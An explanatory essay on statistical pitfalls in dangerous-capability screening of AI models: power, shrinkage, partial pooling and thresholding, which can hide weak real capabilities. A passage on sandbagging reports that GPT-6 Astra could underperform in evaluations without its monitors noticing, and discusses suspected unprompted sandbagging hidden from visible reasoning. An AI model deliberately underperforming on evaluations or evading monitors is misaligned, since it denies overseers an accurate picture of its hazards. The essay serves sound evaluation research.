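# Selective reporting and missed detections when AI models are screened for many dangerous capabilities

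## What is decided when a model is screened for many dangerous capabilities?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause serious harm, such as designing a pathogen or breaking into a guarded computer network. Developers run these tests on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems of their time) before release, and government institutes and specialist organisations run others. A model usually goes through an evaluation suite, a set of tests that covers many candidate capabilities (hazardous skills or behaviours that the model may or may not have). The developer then has to decide which of the scores show a real capability. Safeguards, the terms of release and the public account of the model's risks all depend on that decision.

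Each score depends partly on chance. A model that solves a task once may fail at the next attempt, and a different choice of questions would have produced a different score. Across dozens of tests, some scores will be high by luck for capabilities the model lacks, and some will be low for capabilities that are real but weak. A strict rule for deciding which scores show real capabilities omits weak ones, but a lax rule reports so many capabilities the model lacks that readers stop taking the report seriously.

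In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno of the Washington think tank CSIS calls a capability dangerous when it weakens a real obstacle on a credible route to harm. Evaluators cannot observe this directly, so they measure performance on a task and infer how much closer a particular person, or the model itself, has come to causing harm.

### What a suite contains

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 describes a fairly typical screening. A system card is a developer's description of a new model and its test results. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself and got some from outside partners, including the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

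The biology part consists of five automated evaluations, three on known biological weapons and two on skills that could help with novel ones. One evaluation consists of two long virology tasks, on which Anthropic counts a score above 0.80 as notable. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.802 and 0.872. On a multiple-choice virology test with images, it scored 0.59, against an expert average of 0.221. In a test of designing DNA fragments that slip past the screening of gene-synthesis companies, it succeeded for 7 of 10 pathogens, below Anthropic's lower level of concern, which was 10. For the two evaluations on novel biology, Anthropic gave the model eight attempts per condition and compared its average with a baseline. The model exceeded both baselines, which were the 75th percentile of 57 human participants in an RNA design task and the score of a specialised protein model in a task about viral shells.

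Tests for other hazards use different measures. In ExploitBench, one of the cyber tests, the model makes five attempts to exploit each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. It collects up to 16 "flags" for progress towards a full break-in, and Claude Opus 5 averaged 9.62. For autonomy, Anthropic reports a set of AI research tasks but no longer relies on them, because recent models pass the top human marks on all but two. Tests of covert action measure a stealth rate, which is roughly how often a model does something forbidden without a monitor noticing. Chemistry got no dedicated expert probing, and Anthropic held no trials with human participants, because it judged that the model did not push the frontier beyond its earlier Claude Mythos 5.

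An institute's test can be a single expensive task. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and had models try to take control of part of it. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, which helps explain why evaluators do not repeat such tests hundreds of times.

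Screening a model for many dangerous capabilities produces many scores, which the developer usually uses to assign the model a capability level in each risk area. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record by a company that tests AI safeguards, covers 17 benchmarks in 9 risk areas and has reports on 78 model releases. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has one group of biological evaluations for a "High" level of capability and another for a "Critical" level, as well as evaluations for cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. These levels come from the company's Preparedness Framework, a policy that ties safeguards to capabilities. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the outcome for GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry, and High for self-improvement.

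### From a score to a finding

The effect is the true size of what a test measures, such as a success rate or a gain over a baseline. Evaluators observe only an estimate of it, and the standard error is how far chance typically puts the estimate from the effect. For a success rate p over n independent tasks, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). If a model solves half of 100 tasks, its estimated success rate is 50%, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. With 400 tasks, the standard error would be 2.5 points.

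Some tests are far smaller than that. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, an exploratory test in which the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI built it from 21 unpublished results that seven academics supplied. If evaluators marked each prediction right or wrong, a score of 50% would have a standard error of 11 percentage points, and a 15-point improvement in the model's successor could easily be due to chance.

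Developers often report a 95% confidence interval instead, which extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate. Anthropic gives Claude Opus 5 a score of 162.1 on its index of general capability, with an interval from 158.0 to 167.3, and Claude Mythos 5 a score of 161.3, with an interval from 157.3 to 165.4. The first interval implies a standard error of roughly 2.4, three times the gap between the two models, so Anthropic calls them statistically indistinguishable. The virology score of 0.802 needs the same caution, because a margin of 0.002 over the 0.80 mark is almost no evidence of which side of the mark the true value lies on.

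To decide whether an estimate counts as a finding, statisticians start with a null hypothesis, usually that the effect is zero, and keep it unless the data count strongly against it. They calculate how often they would get an estimate at least as large if the effect were zero. In a one-sided 5% test, they reject the null hypothesis only if this would happen less than 5% of the time. If errors follow a normal distribution (the usual bell curve), the estimate must be more than 1.645 standard errors above zero.

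Such a test can go wrong in two directions. A false alarm is a capability that evaluators report although the effect is zero, and the 5% rule allows one in twenty of these. A missed detection is a real effect that they do not report. Power is the probability that the test detects an effect of a stated size. For the one-sided 5% test

power = Φ(effect ÷ standard error − 1.645),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Power is close to 1 for large effects and sinks towards 0.05 as the effect shrinks to nothing. It follows that "not significant" is a weak statement when power is low. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) the company describes a decline on one image-safety test as not statistically significant. Chance could account for the decline, in other words, but the result does not show that there was none.

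Developers seldom follow this procedure exactly in the evaluations they report in system cards. They tend to compare a score with a fixed threshold and then use judgement, but the same two errors are possible, and seemingly minor procedural choices change how likely each one is. Anthropic, for example, runs its biology tests on several snapshots of the model from different points in training and reports the highest score, to estimate the upper limit of the model's ability. This makes a missed detection less likely and a false alarm more likely. If evaluators tested four equally harmless snapshots independently, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the highest score would produce a false alarm about 19% of the time.

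A judgement can also rest on little evidence. Claude Opus 5 did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on the biology suite, but Anthropic rated it the weaker model for novel weapons, partly because of an open-ended protein-design exercise. Claude Mythos 5 did that exercise once and delivered all 30 designs. An early snapshot of Claude Opus 5 did it twice and failed both times. Three runs are a small sample, and Anthropic acknowledges that it has not run the exercise at scale.

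The usual null hypothesis also puts the burden of proof on whoever claims a danger, but developers sometimes reverse that burden. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was then unreleased. Anthropic likewise treats Claude Opus 5 as able to give significant help with known chemical and biological weapons, while conceding that nobody can say so with full confidence. When the burden is reversed, an uncertain result leads to safeguards instead of going unreported.

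### A suite of forty

In an invented example, a suite tests a model for 40 candidate capabilities, and each measured effect has a standard error of 1. The model lacks 34 of the capabilities, so their true effects are zero. Five are weak, with a true effect of 2, and one is strong, with a true effect of 5. If the standard error is 5 percentage points, a weak capability raises the model's success rate 10 points above the baseline, and the strong one raises it 25 points.

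The evaluators apply a one-sided 5% test to each estimate and report every estimate above 1.645. The test detects a weak effect with probability Φ(2 − 1.645) = Φ(0.355) = 0.64. The 34 zero effects produce an average of 34 × 0.05 = 1.7 false alarms.

| Effects | Number | True value | Chance that evaluators report each one | Average number in the report | Average number missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
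| Zero | 34 | 0 | 0.05 | 1.7 | none to miss |
| Weak | 5 | 2 | 0.64 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Strong | 1 | 5 | over 0.999 | 1.0 | almost 0 |

The strong capability will be reported under practically any rule. Each weak one has a 0.64 chance of being reported, so if the errors are independent, the chance that all five are reported is 0.64^5, or about 11%. On average the report lists about six capabilities, of which one or two do not exist, and omits nearly two that do. The evaluators see only the 40 estimates, so they cannot tell whether an estimate of 1.9 came from a weak capability or from chance error on a capability the model lacks.

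### How a real capability drops out

After the test has run, a weak capability can disappear from the report in three ways. One is shrinkage, a family of methods that move every estimate towards a common value, which lowers the total error across the suite. An estimate of 2 may become 1 and be mistaken for noise by a reader.

Selection is harsher because it keeps some effects and drops the rest. The 5% test already drops a weak capability whose estimate happens to be 1.5, and evaluators who correct for the number of tests raise the threshold further. They do so because, without some correction, the number of false alarms grows as tests are added to the suite.

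In the remaining route, a developer obtains a result and does not publish it, whatever the size of the estimate. Anthropic, for example, publishes only a limited amount of its internal data on how much AI speeds up its own research, for competitive reasons. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three model reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a reporting standard, to examine how much detail developers give about their chemical and biological tests. An unpublished result may be sound, and people inside the company may act on it, but outsiders cannot.

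In all three cases the raw results contain a trace of the capability, so someone could re-examine them. The problem is worse when the test never brought the capability out, because the results then contain no trace of it. Elicitation means using prompts, tools and further training to get a model's best performance, and Anthropic calls it challenging and error-prone even for experts. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe a test of exploiting one class of software flaw, on which GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded 5% of the time. With a better scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, the same model reached 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. They conclude that evaluations can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound. According to Help Net Security, AISI similarly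 warned that better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the results of its network test.

Safety training can hide a capability too, because a model that refuses a question earns no mark for it. Evaluators can see these refusals and adjust for them. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) describes how OpenAI scored GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology version of GPT-6 Astra, on a test of hazardous knowledge. The model got 78.3% of the answers right, just under the indicative threshold of 80% for High capability. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 85.0%. That adjustment risks a false alarm, since the model would surely have got some of those questions wrong. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity organisation SecureBio instead left refused questions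 out of its scores and also tested a variant without biological safeguards.

Evaluators can't detect sandbagging, in which a model quietly does less than it can, by counting refusals. In adversarial tests that pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, OpenAI found that the model could underperform in evaluations without the monitors noticing. For GPT-6.2 Astra, thezvi suspects that something similar happened unprompted, because scores on OpenAI's High-level biology tests slipped a little and outside evaluators disagreed about whether the model had improved. This is hard to confirm, because ordinary noise or a lack of new biology skill would produce much the same results. Anthropic looked for direct evidence by checking 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts from dangerous-capability tests for sandbagging or refusals. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes this check and objects that a model need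 not reveal a plan to sandbag in its visible reasoning.

More repetitions do not correct for poor elicitation. They narrow the standard error around whatever performance the evaluators elicited, so a badly elicited test can give a precise but wrong estimate. In the suite of forty, if the evaluators failed completely to elicit the strong capability, its estimate would scatter around 0 instead of 5, and its chance of reaching the report would fall from near certainty to one in twenty. The example therefore assumes that every test elicits the full effect, which is generous for any real suite.

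## How can estimates that are more accurate overall hide weak effects?

Shrinkage moves every estimate towards a common value, which lowers the total error across a suite. But the total can fall even when estimates for some capabilities get worse, because large gains for others outweigh the losses. The capabilities with worse estimates can be the ones that matter most.

### The James–Stein result

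Suppose evaluators measure forty effects, each with normally distributed error and a standard error of 1. The natural estimate of each effect is its own measurement. Statisticians often judge the whole set of estimates by its total squared error, which is the sum of the squared errors of the individual estimates. For the raw measurements, this total averages 40, or 1 per effect.

In 1956 the statistician Charles Stein proved that, for three or more effects, some other estimator always does better by this criterion. In 1961, James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, gave a simple formula for one. They multiplied every measurement by

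1 − (k − 2)/S,

where k is the number of effects and S is the sum of the squared measurements. If the measurements are mostly small, the factor is well below 1 and the estimates move a long way towards zero. If they are large, the estimates hardly move. Whatever the true effects are, the expected total squared error is lower than for the raw measurements. The gain is greatest when every true effect is zero, because the expected total is then only 2, however many effects there are. It rises towards k as the true effects grow.

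The proof does not require the effects to be related. Efron and Morris (1977) explained the result using baseball players. For three or more players, a statistician can expect to predict future batting averages more accurately overall than by extrapolating each player's own average, whatever the players' true abilities. The same would hold for a virology score, a hacking score and the weight of a parcel, if all three were measured with equal precision. However, the theorem guarantees only a lower expected total squared error, so any individual estimate may be less accurate. Squared error also counts an underestimate the same as an overestimate of equal size, although underrating a hazard may do far more harm than overrating it.

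### The empirical Bayes reading

A second way to reach the formula makes it less mysterious. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, treated the true effects as draws from a normal distribution with mean M and variance τ². Each measurement adds an error with variance σ², which is the squared standard error. The measurements therefore vary more than the true effects do, with a variance of τ² + σ². The highest ones are usually high partly through luck, so the best guess about the effect behind them lies closer to the mean:

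shrunken estimate = M + B × (estimate − M), where B = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

B is the share of the variance that comes from real differences between the effects. If evaluators keep a fraction b of each estimate's distance from the mean, measurement noise adds b²σ² to the expected squared error, and the pull towards the mean adds (1 − b)²τ². The sum is smallest when b equals B, where it equals Bσ². The raw estimates have b = 1 and an error of σ².

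If evaluators knew M and τ², this would be ordinary Bayesian estimation, which combines data with a prior, a distribution describing what to expect before measuring. They usually know neither, so empirical Bayes estimation estimates the prior from the same measurements. Efron and Morris estimated M as the average measurement and, with σ² = 1, estimated 1 − B as (k − 3)/S, where S is now the sum of squared distances from that average. This is the James–Stein formula with the average in place of zero, and its guarantee holds for four or more effects.

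Efron and Morris tested shrinkage on 18 baseball players. They took each player's batting average (the share of attempts that produce a hit) over his first 45 attempts in 1970 and predicted his average for the rest of the season. On a scale that makes the errors about equal, shrinkage cut the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01, and it improved the estimate for 15 of the 18 players. But it kept only 21% of each estimate's distance from the mean, which made it underestimate Roberto Clemente, whom Efron and Morris had included because he was unusually good. He hit .400 at first and .346 afterwards, but his shrunken estimate was .290.

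Suppose a scout had used their data to report every player who would bat above a threshold of .300 for the rest of the season. Of the 18 players, only Clemente, Munson and Scott did. Going by the early averages, the scout would have reported six players and been right only about Clemente. The shrunken estimates had less than a third of the total error, but the highest was .290, so a scout using them would have reported nobody and missed all three.

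### The suite of forty after shrinkage

In the suite of forty, 34 effects are zero, five are 2 and one is 5. Their mean is 15/40 = 0.375, and their variance τ² is 45/40 − 0.375², or about 0.98. Since σ² is 1, B is 0.98/1.98, or about 0.50. Evaluators estimating B from the 40 results would typically get a value between 0.4 and 0.6. With the exact values, every estimate moves about halfway to 0.375.

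| Effects | Number | Total squared error, raw | Total squared error, shrunken | Average shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 34 | 34 | 9.6 | 0.19 |
| Weak (2) | 5 | 5 | 4.6 | 1.18 |
| Strong (5) | 1 | 1 | 5.7 | 2.67 |
| All | 40 | 40 | about 20 | 0.375 |

The total error halves, but nearly all of the improvement comes from the 34 capabilities that the model lacks. The estimates for the weak capabilities improve by almost nothing, and the error on the strong one grows nearly sixfold.

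Efron's textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* shows the same pattern in a simulation of 1,000 sets of measurements. Nine of the true effects were between −0.81 and 1.89, and the tenth was 4. Shrinkage lowered the average total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13 but raised the tenth effect's average squared error from 1.08 to 2.04. According to Efron and Morris, with k effects, the expected squared error for a single effect can in the worst case be k/4 times that of the raw measurement, or ten times for forty effects. They reduced this risk by limiting how far shrinkage can move any estimate from its raw measurement.

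Suppose the evaluators report every capability whose estimate is above 1.5. The raw estimate of a weak capability is above 1.5 with probability Φ(2 − 1.5) = 0.69. The shrunken estimate is above 1.5 only if the raw one is above 0.375 + 1.125/B, or 2.64, which happens with probability Φ(2 − 2.64) = 0.26. Shrinkage therefore lowers the average number of weak capabilities in the report from 3.5 to 1.3, but it also lowers the average number of false alarms from 2.3 to about 0.14.

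Weak capabilities are as easy to distinguish from the others after shrinkage as before. All 40 tests have the same precision, so every estimate shrinks by the same proportion and the ranking stays the same. A raw estimate of 1.5 becomes 0.93. If the evaluators lowered their threshold to 0.93, they would report the same capabilities as they did from the raw results. The weak capabilities go unreported only because the evaluators kept the old threshold after the estimates shrank.

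This could happen in practice if a developer sets a threshold for raw scores, such as Anthropic's mark of 0.80 on its virology tasks, and a statistician later replaces the raw scores with shrunken ones. The problem is worse with higher thresholds. If the evaluators reserved their top capability level for estimates above 4, the raw estimate of the strong capability would reach that level 84% of the time, but the shrunken estimate would reach it less than 1% of the time.

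If a capability becomes dangerous at a true effect of 1.5, there is an argument for keeping that threshold for shrunken estimates, because they are better guesses of the true effect than raw estimates. But a capability may still be dangerous when its shrunken estimate is below the threshold. Under the normal model, a raw estimate of 2 implies a true effect of about 1.18, with a standard deviation of 0.70, which leaves a one in three chance that the true effect is above 1.5. How large a chance should lead to a report depends on how much harm would come from missing a dangerous capability and how much from a false alarm.

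### Tests with few trials

Real suites mix tests that evaluators repeat hundreds of times with tests that they run only a handful of times. If one test has a quarter as many trials as the others, its standard error is 2 and σ² is 4. B for that test is 0.98/4.98, or about 0.20, and a raw estimate of 2 becomes about 0.7. A raw estimate of 1.2 from one of the other tests becomes 0.78, so it ranks above the estimate that started at 2.

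The small test's raw estimate must be at least about 6.1 to pass a threshold of 1.5 after shrinkage. A weak capability would reach that 2% of the time. Even the strong capability would pass only 30% of the time, compared with 96% if the threshold were applied to its raw estimate. Lowering the threshold for the whole suite cannot undo this, because the amount of shrinkage depends on each test's precision.

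Efron and Morris describe a study of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, that tested 5,171 people in 36 cities in El Salvador. It compared the number of infections in each city with the number expected from the ages of the people tested. The city with the highest result had 29% more infections than expected, but with a standard error of 30 percentage points. Shrinkage cut its excess to 3.5% and moved it from first place to twelfth. The next city had an excess of 21% with a standard error of about 4 points, and shrinkage reduced its excess only to 19%.

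Both adjustments make statistical sense, since the first city's result was mostly noise. But an official who saw only the shrunken figures might think that city was ordinary, when nobody knew much about it. Evaluators of AI models have the same problem with their most realistic tests, which are often the most expensive. A test like AISI's simulated company network will have few trials, so shrinkage will change its result a lot. To prevent a misreading, evaluators can publish the raw estimate and the number of trials beside the shrunken figure.

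### Which capabilities share a distribution?

The James–Stein guarantee holds even for unrelated effects, but it covers only their total error. Evaluators who want to treat a shrunken estimate as the best guess about one particular capability need the stronger assumption that the effects are exchangeable. This means that, before seeing the results, they have no reason to expect any of the effects to be larger than the others. Efron asks which other cases should inform the estimate for each one.

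The assumption is reasonable for some groups of tests. Twenty exploit tasks of similar difficulty require much the same skills, so a model's success on nineteen of them is evidence about the twentieth. The assumption is much harder to defend for a suite that combines exploits with the design of viral shells and the evasion of monitors, because the developer may have trained the model heavily on code, or trained it to refuse biology questions. The scores are also in different units, such as flags, success rates and gains over human baselines. Evaluators have to convert them to a common scale before averaging them, and the result depends on the conversion they choose.

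The choice of group can matter more than any other part of the calculation. Suppose all six real capabilities in the suite of forty are among eight cyber tests, and the evaluators shrink these eight separately. The group mean is 1.875 and B is 0.68. With the threshold still at 1.5, the chance of detecting a weak capability rises from 0.26 to 0.75, compared with 0.69 for raw estimates. False alarms average only 0.2. This is the best case for shrinkage, because a well-chosen group reduces both missed detections and false alarms.

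A badly chosen group has the opposite effect. If the evaluators added 40 more tests for capabilities that the model lacks and shrank all 80 results together, B would fall to 0.35 and the chance of detecting a weak capability would drop to 0.02, although the weak capabilities and their own tests would be unchanged. Poor elicitation of one capability can make others harder to detect in the same way. If the evaluators failed to elicit the strong capability in the original suite, so that its effect appeared to be zero, B would fall to 0.30. The chance of detecting each of the five weak capabilities would then be about 0.01, even though the evaluators had elicited those five properly.

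Evaluators can use what they know about the tests without splitting them into groups. Efron describes a version of the method that shrinks estimates towards a regression line instead of a common mean. His example is kidney function, which declines with age, so each person's estimate moves towards the value expected for their age. An evaluator could similarly shrink each result towards the value expected from the hazard area or from an earlier model's score on the same test.

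The adjusted estimates also depend on the assumed shape of the distribution. A normal distribution describes the suite of forty poorly, because most of the effects in the suite are exactly zero and one is far from the rest. If evaluators knew the actual mixture of effects, they would lower a raw estimate of 5 only to about 4.8, while the normal model lowers it to 2.7. For a raw estimate of 2, they would calculate a chance of about 52% that the capability was real. The normal model cannot give such a probability, because it assumes that every effect differs at least slightly from zero.

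### How AI evaluators use partial pooling

In AI evaluation, shrinkage usually comes from a hierarchical model, which treats the effects as draws from a shared distribution and estimates that distribution and the individual effects together. Statisticians call this partial pooling because it lies between giving every test the same estimate and estimating each test's effect separately.

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at AISI introduced *HiBayES*, a framework and software for such statistical models. They start from the observation that evaluation data come in layers, with repeated attempts at a question, questions within a benchmark, and benchmarks within a domain such as coding. They expect the approach to be most useful for expensive tests with fewer than about 20 data points.

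They demonstrated the hierarchical model in three analyses of two datasets. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical model estimated success rates of 0.47 for coding and 0.84 for reasoning, close to the raw averages. Its estimate of overall performance was midway between the two domains, whereas the raw average over all questions was closer to the reasoning score because there were more reasoning questions. In another analysis, they compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks of 257 to 3,498 questions each. With the hierarchical model, they found the same two differences as with conventional tests, both in favour of GPT-4o.

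The last analysis used results from GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks that models attempt using tools. Four models produced 11,650 results, with ten attempts per task in each setting. On most tasks, a model either succeeded every time or failed every time. A statistical model that gave each task its own success rate fitted these results better than one that did not. More reasoning effort improved o3-mini's performance at every difficulty level. It also improved o1's performance on easy and medium tasks, but the estimate for hard tasks was compatible with no effect.

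These demonstrations cannot show how often partial pooling misses a weak effect, because nobody knows the true effects. Two of them also have so many questions per benchmark that shrinkage barely changes the results. The prior in the comparison of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o would matter far more in a small suite. The statistical model uses the log-odds of success, and its prior gives a 95% chance that the spread between benchmarks in a domain is below 0.2, or about 5 percentage points near a success rate of 50%. If the spread were 0.1 and a test had only 20 tasks, with half of them solved, B would be 0.01/(0.01 + 0.2), or about 0.05, so the estimate would lose 95% of its distance from the mean. Strong differences in the data could raise the estimated spread, but a few small tests might not be enough.

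Luettgau and colleagues also discuss results near a threshold. If a developer regards more than 25% correct answers as concerning, they ask, is 24.9% harmless and 25.1% risky? A single figure cannot settle this, so they recommend basing the decision on the uncertainty around it. They use a 95% credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right. This makes weak capabilities harder to miss, because a score of 24.9% with an interval from 20% to 30% does not rule out a true value above the threshold.

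Their rule for comparing two models is less safe, because they conclude that the models perform equally well whenever the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one. Suppose an older model succeeds in 20% of 1,000 attempts, with an interval of about 17.5% to 22.5%, and a new model succeeds in 30% of 20 attempts, with an interval of roughly 10% to 50%. The first interval lies inside the second, so the models would count as equivalent, although the new model could easily be 20 points better. Running fewer trials on the new model widens its interval, which makes evaluators more likely to conclude that nothing has changed.

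The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has applied pooling to a different part of the problem. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish an AI model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on all questions of that kind. Their statistical model estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model. They tested their method in a simulation and on 22 frontier models with three benchmarks (GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite).

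According to NIST's *New Report*, an announcement of the publication, this method gave similar estimates of general accuracy to the simple average, but with narrower confidence intervals. Narrower intervals make weak effects easier to detect. In the suite of forty, reducing the standard error from 1 to 0.8 would raise the power of the 5% test against a weak effect from 0.64 to 0.80. Measuring general accuracy instead of accuracy on the fixed questions can make differences harder to detect, since some pairs of models differed significantly on the fixed questions but not on questions of that kind in general. The announcement gives no rate of missed detections, and none of the three benchmarks is a screen for many separate hazards.

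*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (ICML 2026) compares four ways of measuring uncertainty: the ordinary confidence interval, two bootstraps that repeatedly resample the data (one by question, the other by whole cluster), and a hierarchical Bayesian model. On question-and-answer benchmarks and one agentic benchmark, the methods that ignored the data's hierarchical structure gave biased estimates, which could lead evaluators to see nonexistent differences between models. On the agentic benchmark, when the amount of data varied, the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning changed a quarter as much as the cluster bootstrap's.

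That stability is useful when each attempt is expensive, but it is little evidence that a method detects weak effects. An estimator that always returned the same number would be stable and never detect anything. To measure missed detections, researchers would have to plant weak effects of known size in simulated suites, or gradually weaken a known capability in a real model, and count how often each method detected the effect or capability.

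According to the paper's abstract, hierarchical models are still rarely used in AI evaluations, so partial pooling has probably not hidden many dangerous capabilities so far. But government institutes in Britain and the United States now promote the method, and the risk will grow if developers adopt it while keeping thresholds they wrote for raw scores.

### Pooling in place of corrections for many tests

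Luettgau and colleagues say that their approach needs no adjustment for multiple comparisons, because a single statistical model estimates everything at once. *HiBayES*, a web summary of the work by the UK AI Security Institute, also says that the approach can compare many models or benchmarks without statistical adjustments. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) had already made the underlying argument for social science research in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, a preprint of an article published in 2012.

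One example is a programme that provided home visits and child care for premature and underweight infants at eight sites in the United States. The effect was significant at seven sites when each was tested separately, but at only five with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. The correction widens the intervals around the estimates without changing the estimates themselves. Partial pooling instead moves the eight estimates towards each other, and it moves the most uncertain ones furthest.

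Gelman and colleagues give two main reasons for preferring this. First, they think effects are rarely exactly zero, so guarding against false alarms in the strict sense is the wrong priority. They worry more about getting an effect's sign or size wrong, including by calling a large effect small. Second, they argue that all the sites measure the same phenomenon, so it makes no sense to ignore seven of them when estimating the eighth. They say pooling makes comparisons more cautious but keeps the power to detect real differences, which many traditional corrections lose.

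The claim about power can be checked on the suite of forty. Suppose the evaluators fit the normal model with the known mean and variance, and report a capability if its effect has at least a 95% probability of being above zero under that model. The table compares this rule with the others.

| Reporting rule | Raw estimate needed | Chance of detecting a weak effect | Average false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
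| Raw estimate above 1.5 | 1.50 | 0.69 | 2.3 |
| One-sided 5% test | 1.645 | 0.64 | 1.7 |
| Pooled, 95% probability of an effect above zero | 1.95 | 0.52 | 0.9 |
| Pooled estimate above 1.5 | 2.64 | 0.26 | 0.14 |

Gelman and colleagues are right that pooling can reduce power less than a traditional correction does. The chance of detecting a weak effect would be only 0.15 with the Bonferroni correction, compared with 0.52 for the pooled rule based on probability. But pooling still has less power than the plain 5% test, and the loss becomes severe if the evaluators compare the pooled estimate with a threshold meant for raw estimates.

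Pooling is also no better here at telling a weak capability from one that the model lacks. Because the tests are equally precise, any rule about pooled estimates is equivalent to a rule about raw ones, and reporting every raw estimate above 1.95 would produce the same list. Pooling helps here by using the data to choose the cutoff and by giving more believable sizes for most of the results. Under the 5% test, false alarms have an average raw estimate of about 2.1, which makes them look like weak capabilities. Pooling reduces that average to 1.2. But it also shrinks the estimate for the strong capability to about half its true size, which is one of the mistakes that Gelman and colleagues most want to avoid.

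Their doubt about effects of exactly zero may not apply to dangerous capabilities either. They accept that controlling the share of false alarms makes sense in genetics, where a few effects are real and a vast number are zero. A suite of hazard tests may be more like genetics than like eight sites of one childcare programme, because a model with no workable way to break into a network will fail however often it tries.

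The claim that pooling needs no adjustment is therefore true only in the sense that evaluators need no separate correction, because the shared distribution already makes the results more cautious. Estimating all the capabilities at once would not be enough. If the model gave each capability its own wide prior instead of a shared distribution, the estimates would hardly move, and a threshold of 1.5 would let through the same 2.3 false alarms as before.

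## What happens to weak effects when a method keeps only some of them?

Partial pooling shrinks every estimate but keeps all forty in the results, so a reader who doubts the threshold can choose a lower one. Selection replaces the smaller estimates with zero, which removes that option, and it also distorts the estimates that remain.

### From the lasso to a threshold

Hard thresholding, the simplest selection method, leaves an estimate unchanged if it is further from zero than a threshold λ and replaces it with zero otherwise. Soft thresholding replaces the same estimates with zero, but also moves the remaining ones towards zero by λ. With λ = 2, both methods turn an estimate of 1.9 into zero, while an estimate of 3 stays at 3 under hard thresholding and becomes 1 under soft thresholding. A developer that reports only the scores above a fixed mark is in effect using hard thresholding.

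Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, introduced a selection method for regression, which predicts an outcome from several predictors and gives each predictor a coefficient. Ordinary least squares picks the coefficients with the smallest sum of squared prediction errors. The lasso does the same under a limit on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. This is equivalent to minimising

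½ × (sum of squared prediction errors) + λ × (sum of absolute coefficients)

for some λ.

If the predictors are orthogonal (uncorrelated, and here scaled to unit length), this splits into a separate problem for each coefficient. Let b be the least-squares estimate of one coefficient. The lasso then chooses the β that minimises ½(b − β)² + λ|β|. When b is positive, raising β from zero increases the penalty at the rate λ and reduces the squared term at the rate b − β. If b is below λ, any increase in β adds more to the penalty than it removes from the squared term, so the best β is exactly zero. If b is above λ, the total falls until b − β equals λ, so the best β is b − λ. Setting small estimates to zero and shrinking the rest by λ in this way is called soft thresholding.

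Tibshirani points out that best-subset selection, which keeps the few predictors that fit the data best, becomes hard thresholding when the predictors are orthogonal. Ridge regression in that case multiplies every coefficient by the same factor, much like linear shrinkage. A suite of separate tests is an orthogonal case, because each result carries information only about its own effect. If one long exercise drew on several capabilities, the predictors would overlap, and the lasso might assign the whole score to one capability and drop the others.

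### The universal threshold

David Donoho and Iain Johnstone (1994) proposed the threshold σ√(2 log m), where σ is the standard error, m is the number of effects and the logarithm is natural. If all m estimates were pure noise, the largest would be unlikely to go much above this threshold. For the suite of forty, the threshold is √(2 log 40) = 2.72 standard errors.

If a weak capability has a true effect of 2, its estimate exceeds the threshold of 2.72 with probability Φ(2 − 2.72), or 0.24. Thresholding therefore sets the estimate to zero about 76% of the time.

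| Effects | Chance of surviving | Average survivor, hard | Average survivor, soft | Total squared error, hard | Total squared error, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (34) | 0.007 | 3.0 above or below zero | 0.3 above or below zero | 2.1 | 0.04 |
| Weak (5) | 0.24 | 3.3 | 0.6 | 17.6 | 17.9 |
| Strong (1) | 0.99 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 8.3 |
| All 40 | | | | about 21 | about 26 |

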